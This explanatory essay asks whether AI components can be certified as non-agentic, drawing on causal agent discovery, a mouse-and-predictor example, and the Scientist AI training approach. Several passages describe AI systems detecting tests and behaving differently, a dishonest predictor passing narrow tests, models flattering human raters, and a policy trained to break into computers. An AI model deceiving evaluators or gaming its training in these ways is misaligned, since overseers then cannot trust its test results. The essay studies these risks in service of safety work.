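# Can an AI component be certified as non-agentic for use in systems its certifiers have not seen?

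## What a certificate of non-agency would have to promise

Most AI products are assemblies. One company trains a model, another writes software around it, and a third connects the result to email and a database and gives it to its staff. A *component* is any part of the assembly that somebody tests and supplies separately from the system it will work in, such as a trained model, a function or a module. The *surrounding system* is everything the component connects to in use, including other software, people, other models and whatever process retrains it. The EU AI Act draws a similar line, treating models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own. According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that such laws are meant to give model providers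 and system providers different duties.

Agency is, roughly, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Many researchers think much of the danger in advanced AI comes from agency, because a system that competently pursues a goal may do so in situations its designers never anticipated, and may acquire resources or resist shutdown in the process. A *non-agency certificate* would therefore be useful. It would guarantee, under stated conditions, that a component is not an agent or adds no goal of its own to a system. Such a guarantee is difficult to give because customers connect the component to systems the certifier never saw.

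A thermostat shows how much the connections can matter. Its surrounding system is a heater, a room, some wiring and the people who live there. We can describe the thermostat as trying to keep the room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* observes that we can also say its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, and explain this without mentioning a goal. If someone takes the thermostat off the wall, the switch still closes at 66, but nothing gets warmer. On the wall, the switch runs the heater, the heater warms the room, and the room's temperature affects the switch. This is a *feedback loop*, an arrangement in which a component's outputs affect its own later inputs, its retraining or its selection.

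A language model is harder to classify. By itself, it takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Putting those predictions to use requires a *wrapper* (also called a scaffold), which is the code that calls a component, uses its outputs and determines what to do next. One wrapper prints the model's reply and stops. Another treats the reply as a computer command, runs it, adds the result to the next input and calls the model again until the job is done. The model's internal numbers are identical in both cases, yet most people would call only the second arrangement an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in about this way, describing an agent as, in practice, a language model or similar model with access to tools.

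### Which systems, and which property

Write P for the component and C for a surrounding system. A certificate then has the form:

*For every surrounding system C in a class K, property F holds of C containing P.*

The rating on an electrical fuse is the same kind of promise. K is the class of circuits within the rated voltage, and F is that the fuse breaks the circuit when the current gets too high. The manufacturer has seen almost none of these circuits. This is uncontroversial because engineers agree on what a circuit is and what counts as breaking it. For agency, people agree on neither K nor F, and most disputes over certificates are about one or the other.

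If K contains only the setups in the certifier's laboratory, the certificate is easy to check but of little use to a customer. If K contains everything anyone could build, it includes systems designed to defeat the certificate. The interesting cases lie between these, where K is a class with stated conditions, and at least one theorem of this kind exists. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, study when a group of parts behaves like a single agent with goals that none of its members has. They prove that a part of a higher-level description is not an agent, in any interesting sense, provided that the description is faithful to the underlying system, that it keeps distinct inputs to that part distinct, and that the rules governing the low-level pieces inside that part do not respond to changes elsewhere. The last condition applies to every piece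 the description groups into that part, so a supplier who controls only one piece cannot guarantee it alone.

F causes a different problem. On a loose enough definition, everything is an agent. Jørgensen and his co-authors note that any variable can count as maximising a constant payoff, since every action is then equally good. They therefore exclude such trivial cases and require behaviour that differs from one setting to another. But even a stricter definition leaves choices open. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure a system's agency without first deciding where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these commitments a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as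 having the goal of 20 degrees, if one accepts that as a meaningful goal.

The choice of variables alone can change whether a component counts as an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a thermometer built from a blueprint. A modeller who includes the blueprint as a variable finds that it is the designer's decision, while one who leaves it out finds that the thermometer itself is a decision, aimed at correct readings. Neither modeller is mistaken, so a certificate of non-agency is incomplete unless it specifies which variables the certifier considered.

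### Four promises

People who talk about certifying a component as non-agentic may have any of these in mind:

1. P showed no agency when tested.
2. P is not itself an agent, in any surroundings.
3. No system containing P is an agent.
4. P adds no goal of its own to a system containing it.

The promises are ordered by how much the certifier has to work out, which is not a strict logical order. If anyone could keep promise 3, promise 4 would follow, since a system without goals has no added goals. Promise 4 comes last because it requires someone to trace each goal in a finished system to its source.

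The claim that P showed no agency when tested describes only its past behaviour. It is sometimes good evidence, but it covers no system outside the laboratory. It may not be good evidence even about the laboratory, because a system might detect the test and change its behaviour. Certifiers would most want to catch systems that can do this, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that AI systems have begun to do it.

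The claim that no system containing P is an agent is false for every component P. Suppose P is a wire cut from the arm of a robot that finds and fetches parcels, and C is the rest of the robot. Once the wire is soldered back in, C containing P is an agent, if robots ever are, so the wire cannot be certified. Neither can a screw or a multiplication table, because each could also be part of an agent. A standard that nothing can meet does not help anyone choose between a wire and a scheming language model. The claim could be made true by removing from K every surrounding system that would form an agent with P, but it would then be true because of the restriction on K, not because of any property of P.

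The wire is an extreme case of a common pattern. Kenton and his co-authors note that reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and reward, can be goal-directed as a whole even when they consist of several non-agentic components. Defenders of certificates accept this. Bengio and his co-authors state that their guarantees about a predictor do not rule out its use as part of an agentic system.

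That leaves the promise that P is not itself an agent and the promise that P adds no goal of its own. A component can satisfy either one without the other. Suppose the thermostat, with its target temperature fixed at the factory, is connected to a controller that tries out heaters, coolers and open windows until the thermostat stops signalling. If the heater began to cool the room, the controller would change its methods but the thermostat would not change anything, which is why Kenton and colleagues do not count an existing thermostat as an agent. The thermostat still adds a goal, because the whole system works toward its target temperature. Conversely, a component might plan and adapt with great skill to achieve whatever goal its user types in, and have no goal of its own.

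One might make "adds no goal of its own" more exact by imagining P replaced with a plain device that does the same advertised job correctly. If the system then stops working toward something it worked toward before, that goal came with P. This test is an illustration, not a definition from the literature, and it is only as clear as the advertised job. If a thermostat's job is "hold the room at 68 degrees", the replacement has the same target, so the test finds no added goal. If the job is "report whether the room is cold", the replacement has no such target, so the target counts as added.

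### A predictor, a mouse and one line of code

An example from Kenton and colleagues helps compare the two remaining promises. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse wants the cheese. On their account, the mouse is an agent because it would change its choice if someone moved the cheese and it had a chance to find out.

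Now take the mouse's mind away and put two pieces of software in its place. (Neither is in the original paper.) The component is a fixed predictor. It reads a description of the world and reports, for each move, the chance of reaching the cheese. There are two ways to reach cheese by choosing right: the move succeeds and the cheese is on the right, or the move fails and the cheese is on the left. With *p* for the chance that a move succeeds and *q* for the chance that the cheese is on the right, the predictor's report for "right" is

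*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and its report for "left" is the remaining 0.30. The wrapper is one line long: make the move with the higher number.

| Move succeeds (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Report for right | Report for left | Move made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

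When the cheese is probably on the left, the figures swap and the mouse goes left. When the ice is so bad that most moves go the wrong way, the mouse aims away from the cheese so that it slides into it. As long as the description stays current, the whole system now seeks cheese rather well. The predictor is the same function in every row of the table, and the same function it was before anyone wrote the wrapper.

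If the rule is reversed so that the mouse makes the move with the lower number, the system avoids cheese just as competently. The predictor still outputs 0.70 and 0.30. Its output does not depend on how anyone will use it, which is the main reason for thinking that this predictor is not itself an agent. It is slightly less clear whether the predictor adds a goal. The preference for more cheese over less is in the wrapper, but the predictor is built to make predictions only about cheese. A general predictor would answer whatever question the wrapper gave it, so the choice of subject would also be made outside the predictor.

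A second predictor has the goal of getting the mouse to the left. It gives "left" the higher number under the original rule and the lower number under the reversed rule, so it would break both promises. But if the certifier tests only with the original rule, and only in worlds where the cheese is probably on the left, this predictor can still pass. The first predictor would give 0.70 for left, and the second could give the same number.

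### Non-agency is not safety

Even if the honest predictor meets every requirement one could reasonably set, it can still be wrong. If it is given yesterday's description, from before someone moved the cheese, it reports 0.70 for a move whose real chance of success is 0.30. Correct predictions can also lead to harm, since "cheese" may stand for a working cyberattack and the wrapper's author may want one. A wrapper whose author meant well can also use excellent predictions to pursue a badly chosen target.

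Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms that would require a predictor to make many coordinated errors. A faulty predictor makes errors too, but nothing coordinates them into a plan, and a bystander has some chance of noticing them one at a time. The argument excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the predictor. It also leaves open whether the guarantees hold when several such predictors interact. Ruling out coordinated errors would be valuable, but a customer would be wrong to read "non-agentic" as "safe".

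There are three positions on whether anyone can issue such a certificate. The first is that certifiers can test a component by changing what its outputs bring about and checking whether it changes its behaviour in response. The second is that they can certify a component by how it was trained. Bengio and his co-authors argue this for their design, Scientist AI, because a predictor whose training never rewarded it for the effects of its predictions has nowhere to acquire a goal from. The third is that nobody can certify a component on its own, because agency belongs to whole systems and a few lines of wrapper code can supply what the component lacks.

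## The case for certifying by causal experiment

People usually rely on intuition when they argue about whether a piece of software is an agent, so they can disagree about whether a chatbot in a loop has a goal or is just a text predictor with some code around it. Kenton and colleagues proposed to settle such arguments by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They also worked out which interventions would show whether a system meets this definition.

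The main argument for intervening is that success alone is weak evidence of a goal. Someone who only watches a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will see it stop the water perfectly, but the rock will stay the same size if the pipe is widened. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. Kenton and colleagues describe agents as systems "moved by reasons", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

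Methods that only record behaviour can mistake a rock for an agent. Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent to the extent that one can compress a description of its behaviour by stating its objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this test considers only what the system actually does, so it may make that mistake. The test also works badly for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description is already too short to compress.

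A certifier faces the same problem with the honest mouse-guiding predictor and the dishonest one, whose goal is to get the mouse to the left. When the cheese is probably on the left, the two can give identical reports, so the certifier can't tell them apart just by watching, however long they watch. They have to change something and see how the predictors respond, and the causal account specifies what to change.

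### Turning rules into variables

A structural causal model lists variables and gives each one an equation that determines its value from other variables and random noise. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the ones whose equations use it. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value or a different equation. If changing A while holding everything else fixed makes B change, the graph has an arrow from A to B.

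Modelling the mouse on the ice takes three variables: the direction it chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Its choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. A graph of these effects describes a single run. It leaves out adaptation because the mouse's way of choosing is contained in an equation, along with *p* (the chance that a move succeeds) and *q* (the chance that the cheese is on the right).

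Kenton and colleagues therefore give each of these ordinary variables a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variables are *p* for position, *q* for getting the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for its choice. Arrows can now run between mechanism variables. If lowering *p* makes the mouse adopt a new decision rule, there is an arrow from *p* to the decision rule. Causal modellers usually assume that no such arrows exist. For instance, physics determines how altitude affects air temperature, and that relationship does not adapt to anything else.

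The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can find out that the change has happened. One way to allow this is to put the mouse on the ice repeatedly and let it learn from earlier rounds. A change to a mechanism lasts for every round, so the mouse has time to adjust. Picking the mouse up once and putting it down on the left changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its rule. To measure the decision rule, the experimenter waits until the mouse has settled into a habit and then watches many rounds (strictly, infinitely many).

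### Responding for the sake of an outcome

An arrow into a rule does not by itself show that a system has a goal. A hotter climate stretches a steel ruler and so changes how its readings depend on length, but the ruler is not aiming at anything. It would stretch just as much if nobody ever used it. The tester needs to distinguish this kind of response from the mouse's.

The tool for this is a *structural mechanism intervention*, which sets a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its causes. For example, setting *p* to 0.5 gives the mouse an even chance of ending up on either side, whatever it chooses. Because the tester changes a mechanism, the mouse can learn about the change.

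An arrow from the mechanism of W to the rule for V is a *terminal edge* if it passes two checks:

- When the tester cuts off W's effects on everything else, the rule for V still responds to W's mechanism.
- When the tester cuts off V's effects on everything else, the rule for V stops responding.

The experimenter cuts off W's effects to find variables that matter only as a means to something else, and V's effects to find responses that serve no purpose, like the ruler's.

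The arrow from *q* to the mouse's decision rule passes both checks. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse responds when somebody moves the cheese. If the tester sets *p* to 0.5, the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, so it has no reason to choose differently when the cheese moves. The arrow from *p* to the decision rule fails because the mouse's position matters only as a way to get cheese. When the tester sets *q* to 0.5, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is.

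### Two algorithms and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm builds the graph from experiments. For each ordered pair of variables, W and V, it holds all the others fixed, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. Otherwise it repeats the test with the others fixed at different values, and it omits the arrow only after trying every combination. Finally, it runs the two cutting checks on every arrow between mechanism variables and marks the terminal edges.

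The second algorithm needs no further experiments. It labels a variable a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility (something an agent is trying to make high) if its mechanism has an outgoing one. Everything else is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance variable. In a system where X causes Y and Y causes Z but no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm correctly finds no agents.

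The paper's Theorem 1 states that the two algorithms together recover exactly the right diagram, with no agent missing and none invented, if five assumptions hold. In plain words, they are:

1. Decisions and utilities form separate clusters, linked by the effects of the decisions on the utilities. Each cluster belongs to one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. Every agent chooses the best policy available to it, whatever mechanisms the tester sets.
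3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same order, so that it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. By intervening on a variable's mechanism, the tester can make the variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Kenton and colleagues regard the clustering assumption as the least benign and show two ways it can fail. If a human and a robot share a single utility, the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. The count is wrong, but a certifier would still learn that there was an agent. The other failure is worse because the algorithm can miss an agent altogether. Suppose that Ann's choice affects only Bob's payoff, while Bob's choice affects both his own payoff and Ann's. Ann's policy can still affect her own payoff, because Bob takes it into account when he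 chooses his. But the only path from her choice to her payoff is through Bob's policy, so the algorithm labels her decision a chance variable. A component that achieved its goals only because other systems anticipated its policy could be missed for the same reason.

### The predictor, tested three ways

The same method applies to the mouse-guiding software, though Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this example.

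The causal model of the honest predictor on its own contains only the description of the world that the predictor reads and the report that it gives. The predictor remains the same function from descriptions to reports however the tester changes the way descriptions come about. No arrow therefore leads into its mechanism, so it is not an agent.

Any component whose outputs have no effects in the model would pass this test, including the dishonest predictor. An arrow into the report's mechanism counts as a terminal edge only if the response stops when the tester cuts off the report's effects. In this model the report has no effects to cut off, so no arrow can qualify. Kenton and colleagues in effect allow for this, because one of their conditions for detecting a decision is that the model include the agent's utility, or at least something on the path to it.

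Now suppose we add the ice, the cheese and the one-line wrapper, which makes the move with the higher number and goes right if the numbers are equal. Suppose also that somebody compiles the description from earlier rounds, so that it eventually reflects any change the tester makes to *p* or *q*.

| What the tester sets | *p* | *q* | Report for right | Report for left | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
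| Cheese mostly on the right | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese mostly on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Move cannot affect position, cheese mostly on the right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right |
| Move cannot affect position, cheese mostly on the left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right |
| Position cannot affect cheese, ordinary ice | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right |
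| Position cannot affect cheese, very slippery ice | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right |

The move responds to the location of the cheese, but stops doing so once moves have no effect. It also stops responding to the ice once position has no effect on the cheese. The mouse shows the same pattern, so the move counts as a decision and the cheese as its utility. The predictor and wrapper together are an agent, even though their code is frozen, because the description gives them current information about the world.

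That verdict depends on treating the predictor's report as part of how the system arrives at a move. Suppose the modeller instead lists the report as a separate variable. Nothing changes the wrapper's rule, "make the move with the higher number", so the move is no longer a decision. The predictor's reports do change with *p* and *q*, but they would change just as much if the wrapper ignored them, so the arrows from *p* and *q* are not terminal and the report is not a decision either. The test now finds no agent, although the system seeks cheese exactly as well as before.

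The more detailed model is also where the test is most useful. If the dishonest predictor's goal is for the mouse to finish on the left, and the tester makes the ice so bad that most moves go the wrong way, the predictor gives the higher number to "right" so that the mouse slides left. It still responds to the ice when the mouse's position has no bearing on the cheese, but stops when the wrapper ignores its reports, because it then has nothing to gain by changing them. The test therefore labels the report a decision and the mouse's position its utility. Passive testing could miss that this predictor responds to what its reports will bring about, while the honest one responds to evidence about the ice and the cheese. An experiment can find this difference, provided that the model includes the outcome the predictor is pursuing and that the predictor can learn what the wrapper does with its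 reports.

### Adding the training process

A third model includes the process that produced the predictor. It resembles an example in the paper about actor-critic learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that splits the work between two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. The action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues give the actor a utility equal to the critic's estimate for the action taken. The critic's utility is

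−(reward − estimate)²,

which is highest when the estimate is exactly right. Their algorithms find two agents here, an actor whose utility is a high estimate and a critic whose utility is accuracy.

The critic's estimates are the same kind of output as the predictor's two numbers, with cheese as the reward. Suppose training tries both moves many times, counts cheese as 1 and no cheese as 0, and adjusts the predictor to minimise its loss, the formula that scores its errors. If the loss is average squared error, with *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.9, the best report for "right" is 0.70. If the trainer switches to absolute error, the best report becomes 1, because cheese turns up more often than not. A report of 1 is then off by 0.30 on average, while a report of 0.70 is off by 0.42. The predictor therefore depends on the loss, which affects nothing else in the model. If the loss did not depend on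 the reports, training would not adjust the predictor towards any particular report. Both checks succeed, so the report is a decision and the utility is a low loss. The predictor was not an agent on its own, but with this training it is the decision of an agent that pursues accuracy.

The one-line wrapper is still not an agent in this model, because nobody retrains it. In the paper's version the actor adapts too, and a diagram that overlooks this can be seriously misleading. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2019 that one could reasonably draw the system with the critic as the only agent. Standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although it is obviously trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues reply that their algorithms would have identified the actor as a decision-maker too, which would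 have kept the modeller from using the wrong diagram. They admit that analysing the correct diagram, with two agents, still requires a theory of joint incentives that they do not supply.

They also draw a coarser diagram in which actor and critic merge into one agent that pursues reward. Jørgensen and colleagues note that the earlier paper gave no argument for this step. For the one-step case, they prove that the merged diagram is a faithful high-level description of the detailed one, and that the merged agent's policy is the best response for obtaining reward. So both diagrams are correct, even though the detailed one has two agents, neither of which pursues reward, and the coarser one has a single agent that does.

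### What each verdict is relative to

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge much of this. On their account, an existing thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Similarly, they hold that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its developers freeze it, while the training process is. They consider this an insight, since it suggests that simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

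The frozen-policy verdict is awkward for a certifier because suppliers often ship frozen policies. If a developer trained a policy to break into computers and then froze it, the policy would keep using the same methods even if they stopped working, so on this definition it is probably not an agent. A certificate that the component is not itself an agent would be true but badly misleading, because the component would still break into computers. A certificate that it adds no goal of its own would be false. To see where the goal came from, the tester would have to include the training process in the test, which usually only the developer can do.

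However, a language model with frozen weights can still adapt. If its input describes a change to a tool, it can use the tool differently, much as the predictor and wrapper respond to an updated description. Modellers could describe this either as a change in policy or as one fixed policy for responding to any input.

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, raised a general form of this problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He wrote that the definition works well once somebody has sorted the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that the variables in a physical system are not already sorted this way. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions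 have objectively right answers.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, answered that repetition can supply the sorting. An appendix to the paper analyses a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Earlier rounds affect its later policy. If the modeller leaves those rounds out of the graph, their influence remains as an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the program's policy, and the graph shows the usual agent. Everitt traced the reflex's agency to evolution, which would have given humans different reflexes in a different environment. He contrasted this with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A certifier would probably care most about that distinction, but Everitt described his thoughts on it as half-developed.

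In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection as Carey, although two of them, including Everitt, also worked on the earlier paper. They say it never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that one can draw essentially the same mouse-and-cheese example with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

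Omitting variables can also change the labels. If the modeller omits an agent's utility but includes its causes, the algorithm labels those causes as utilities. If the modeller omits a decision but includes its effects, it labels the effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues add that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms find any agents. In the Alignment Forum discussion, Zachary Kenton was more optimistic. He had no results, but he expected merging variables to change the number of agents and not whether there were any. The cheese-seeking software appears to be a counterexample, since the test finds no agent when the report is a separate variable but finds one when the modeller merges it into the move. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, which later appeared in a journal, qualifies the main claim by saying that the algorithm finds agents "given a set of variables and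 under certain assumptions".

### A recommender that lost its clean verdict

A system that recommends articles or videos may learn to nudge people toward extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. In 2021 Everitt and others analysed a design meant to prevent this. The system's utility is the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinion, not the number the user actually makes. The recommended content may still change the user's opinion, but in the diagram this change has no effect on the system's utility. They concluded that the system had no incentive to control the user's opinion, and that the design was safe in this respect.

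Kenton and colleagues asked where the user model comes from. In practice, a company would usually learn it from past clicks. If people begin to react differently to what they see, their clicks change, so a model learned from those clicks makes different predictions, and a recommender trained on those predictions adopts a different policy. In terms of mechanisms, there is an arrow from how content changes people's opinions to how the system computes its utility, and another from there to the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which on the causal account distinguishes trying to influence somebody from doing so by accident.

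The original analysis probably assumed a user model that does not depend on past reactions in this way. But the diagram looks the same in both cases, and only the mechanism variables show the difference. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this sort of incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no mechanisms other than those of the decisions have incoming arrows. They say this casts doubt on a number of published analyses, including some of their own.

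The example supports causal experiments, because asking what each mechanism depends on uncovered an incentive that experts had missed. It also shows why such experiments are difficult to turn into certificates. A supplier could sell the same recommendation software, with the same instruction to maximise predicted clicks, to two customers who build their user models differently. One installation would deserve the clean verdict and the other would not, even though the supplier's product would be the same in both.

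### From a verdict to a certificate

The experiments are better suited to proving agency than to ruling it out. A single pair of interventions that changes a rule establishes an arrow, but to establish that there is no arrow, the tester has to try every setting of all the other variables. Kenton has estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does, but the published procedure also runs through the joint settings of all the remaining variables for each pair. With 20 two-valued variables, that makes 380 ordered pairs and 262,144 settings for each pair, or about 100 million comparisons in the worst case. Real mechanisms have many more than two values. More efficient methods exist, but they require further assumptions, and a certifier always has to prove the negative.

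A tester can run some of these experiments without knowing the customer. The mouse-guiding predictor feeds its numbers to a wrapper, and the tester can write stand-in wrappers that use the numbers in many different ways. If the predictor's numbers never depend on which stand-in receives them, that is evidence that it is not trying to steer the mouse. But the theorem requires the tester to be able to set every mechanism in the system to any deterministic function. In an unknown deployment, the mechanisms include how the customer's staff react to the output, how other software uses it and how somebody will choose the next round of training data. The tester cannot set these and may not even know which variables to list.

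The predictor must also be able to learn about each change, since otherwise its failure to respond is not evidence that it is non-agentic. A system with that much information about its surroundings may be able to work out that it is being tested. If it has a goal that it can pursue only after passing, its best policy is to keep its reports the same whatever the tester changes. The theorem covers this case only if the model includes the test's result and its consequences, so the tester would have to model a deployment that nobody has seen.

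Later work has improved the theory without removing these limits. MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score that measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their version of the example, a mouse that can see the cheese and walks toward it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always walks toward it scores 0.69. Computing the score does not require a causal model, but it does require running different policies in the environment of interest, and the certifier does not have access to a customer's environment. The score is also zero for any goal that the system cannot affect, so an unconnected component on a test bench scores zero regardless of its internal workings. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not imply its absence, and that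 two almost identical policies can score very differently if they lead into different situations.

Miehling and colleagues adopt the causal definition and add further conditions. One is that an agent must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This condition helps exclude very simple devices but does little to exclude a capable predictor, which may represent such relationships in detail because it is built to do so.

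Jørgensen and colleagues come closest to the problem of connected parts, and one of their experiments suggests how much the connections matter. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, that each voted on how much to pollute. They then tested how well they could predict the results by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. When countries took the median vote, this cut the prediction error by 88.6% compared with a baseline that assumed nothing would change, and under a more elaborate voting scheme it cut the error by 95.0%. But when each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline. Whether a country behaved like an agent therefore depended on the rule that combined its citizens' votes. They offer this as a proof of concept. Their method starts from a model of the parts and the connections between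 them, so it does not help someone who has only one of the parts.

A defender of causal testing can accept all this and propose that whoever builds each deployed system run the experiments on it, since nobody can set the mechanisms of an unknown deployment in advance. The builder has the wrapper, the tools and the logs. Kenton and colleagues expect their algorithms to be most useful where experiments take few resources, as in software simulations, and software companies already rerun automated tests whenever they change their code. The builder would still need the supplier to explain how it trained the component and on what data.

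This reply seems right, but it gives up on certifying the component. Every new tool, memory or round of retraining creates a new system to test. Even the builder cannot change some mechanisms: they can simulate a changed wrapper, but they cannot decide how real users will form their opinions. A simulation of the users is only as good as the builder's model of them, and in the recommender case that model was wrong. Everitt did not claim to have a practical procedure. He wrote in the Alignment Forum discussion that the main value of the work is to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant".

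## The case for certifying by how the component was trained

A certifier who cannot test a component in every system it will join can instead ask how the component could have acquired a goal. A causal test may find no agent in a frozen hacking policy, but the training records still show what the policy learned to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Scientist AI, the design built on this idea. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the design, compares its predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

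The 2025 paper made its argument without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics for the central component, the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. This paper contains no experiments, and it states what the data preparation must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that LawZero, the organisation building the system, is evaluating each component at increasing scales.

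### How a goal gets into a predictor

Bengio and colleagues worry about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They think it enters today's models by two routes, and they propose to close off both. The first is imitation. People write to persuade, sell and defend themselves, so a model that learns to continue human text may also learn to behave as if it had human drives, such as self-preservation. The second is reward for consequences. When developers train a model on human ratings, they reward answers for their effect on the raters, so the model can raise its score by flattering them.

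To deal with imitation, software rewrites the training data before the Predictor is trained on it. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would tend to repeat the claim. In the rewritten data, each page becomes a record that a certain source made the claim on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. The Predictor learns about the people who make such claims without having to treat the claims as true. Bengio and colleagues call this *epistemic contextualisation*. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements go into the data as facts.

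Whether the Earth is flat then becomes a hidden variable. When a record contains a claim, training makes the Predictor treat the claim's truth as a possible explanation of why somebody made it. Users ask questions in the form reserved for facts, and the Predictor should answer with the probability that something is true, not with what a person would say about it. This is harder in subjects where almost all the data is people's statements, because the Predictor has few recorded facts from which to learn what "true" means there. The paper treats success in those subjects as an assumption for engineers to test.

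Removing reward for consequences means that nothing in the objective, the training updates or the choice of which saved version to release may favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. Avoiding human ratings is therefore not enough, and even well-meant rewards, such as one for preventing accidents, are excluded. The Predictor may still learn to forecast accidents, including ones that its own answers would cause. Training scores these forecasts by how well they agree with what a fixed dataset supports, and acting on a forecast does not change that dataset.

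Under the causal definition of agency, the Predictor together with its training process might still count as an agent that pursues accuracy, as the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' analysis. But during training, it can become more accurate only by changing its answers, not by changing the world, because the data are already fixed. Bengio and colleagues use "non-agentic" to mean roughly that the Predictor's training objective does not depend on the effects of its answers.

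### Relabelling the future

It is easy to forbid rewards for consequences but hard to be sure that training contains none. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a mathematical property that a neutral predictor would have. The intuition, as Fornasiere and colleagues describe it, is that a goal-directed agent breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A predictor without goals should leave such symmetries intact.

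Suppose a council will toss a fair coin tomorrow to decide whether a new library goes in the north or the south of town. (This example is not from the paper.) We can pair each possible future in which the north wins with one in which the coin falls the other way. Because the coin is fair, swapping the two futures in each pair changes no probabilities, and it changes nothing that has already happened. A neutral predictor should therefore give the same answer to a question about the north as to the corresponding question about the south. If the coin favours the north by 70 to 30, the swap does change the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the predictor. There is also no constraint if the council has already decided, because there are no longer two possible outcomes to swap.

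A relabelling σ is an invertible map from the set of possible worlds to itself. It must leave every past variable unchanged and preserve the prior *P*₀, the probabilities the designers assign before the system sees any data. It may rearrange anything else, including the answers the system will publish and their effects. The paper represents all future chance as fair coin flips, which guarantees that many relabellings exist.

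Write *Q*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that predictor *Q* gives to *y* in context *x*, and σ*Q* for the predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer the relabelled question. The paper defines *consequence-invariance* for three things:

- A predictor is invariant if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*) for every question and every relabelling.
- A training objective *J* is invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*), so that relabelling never changes a predictor's score.
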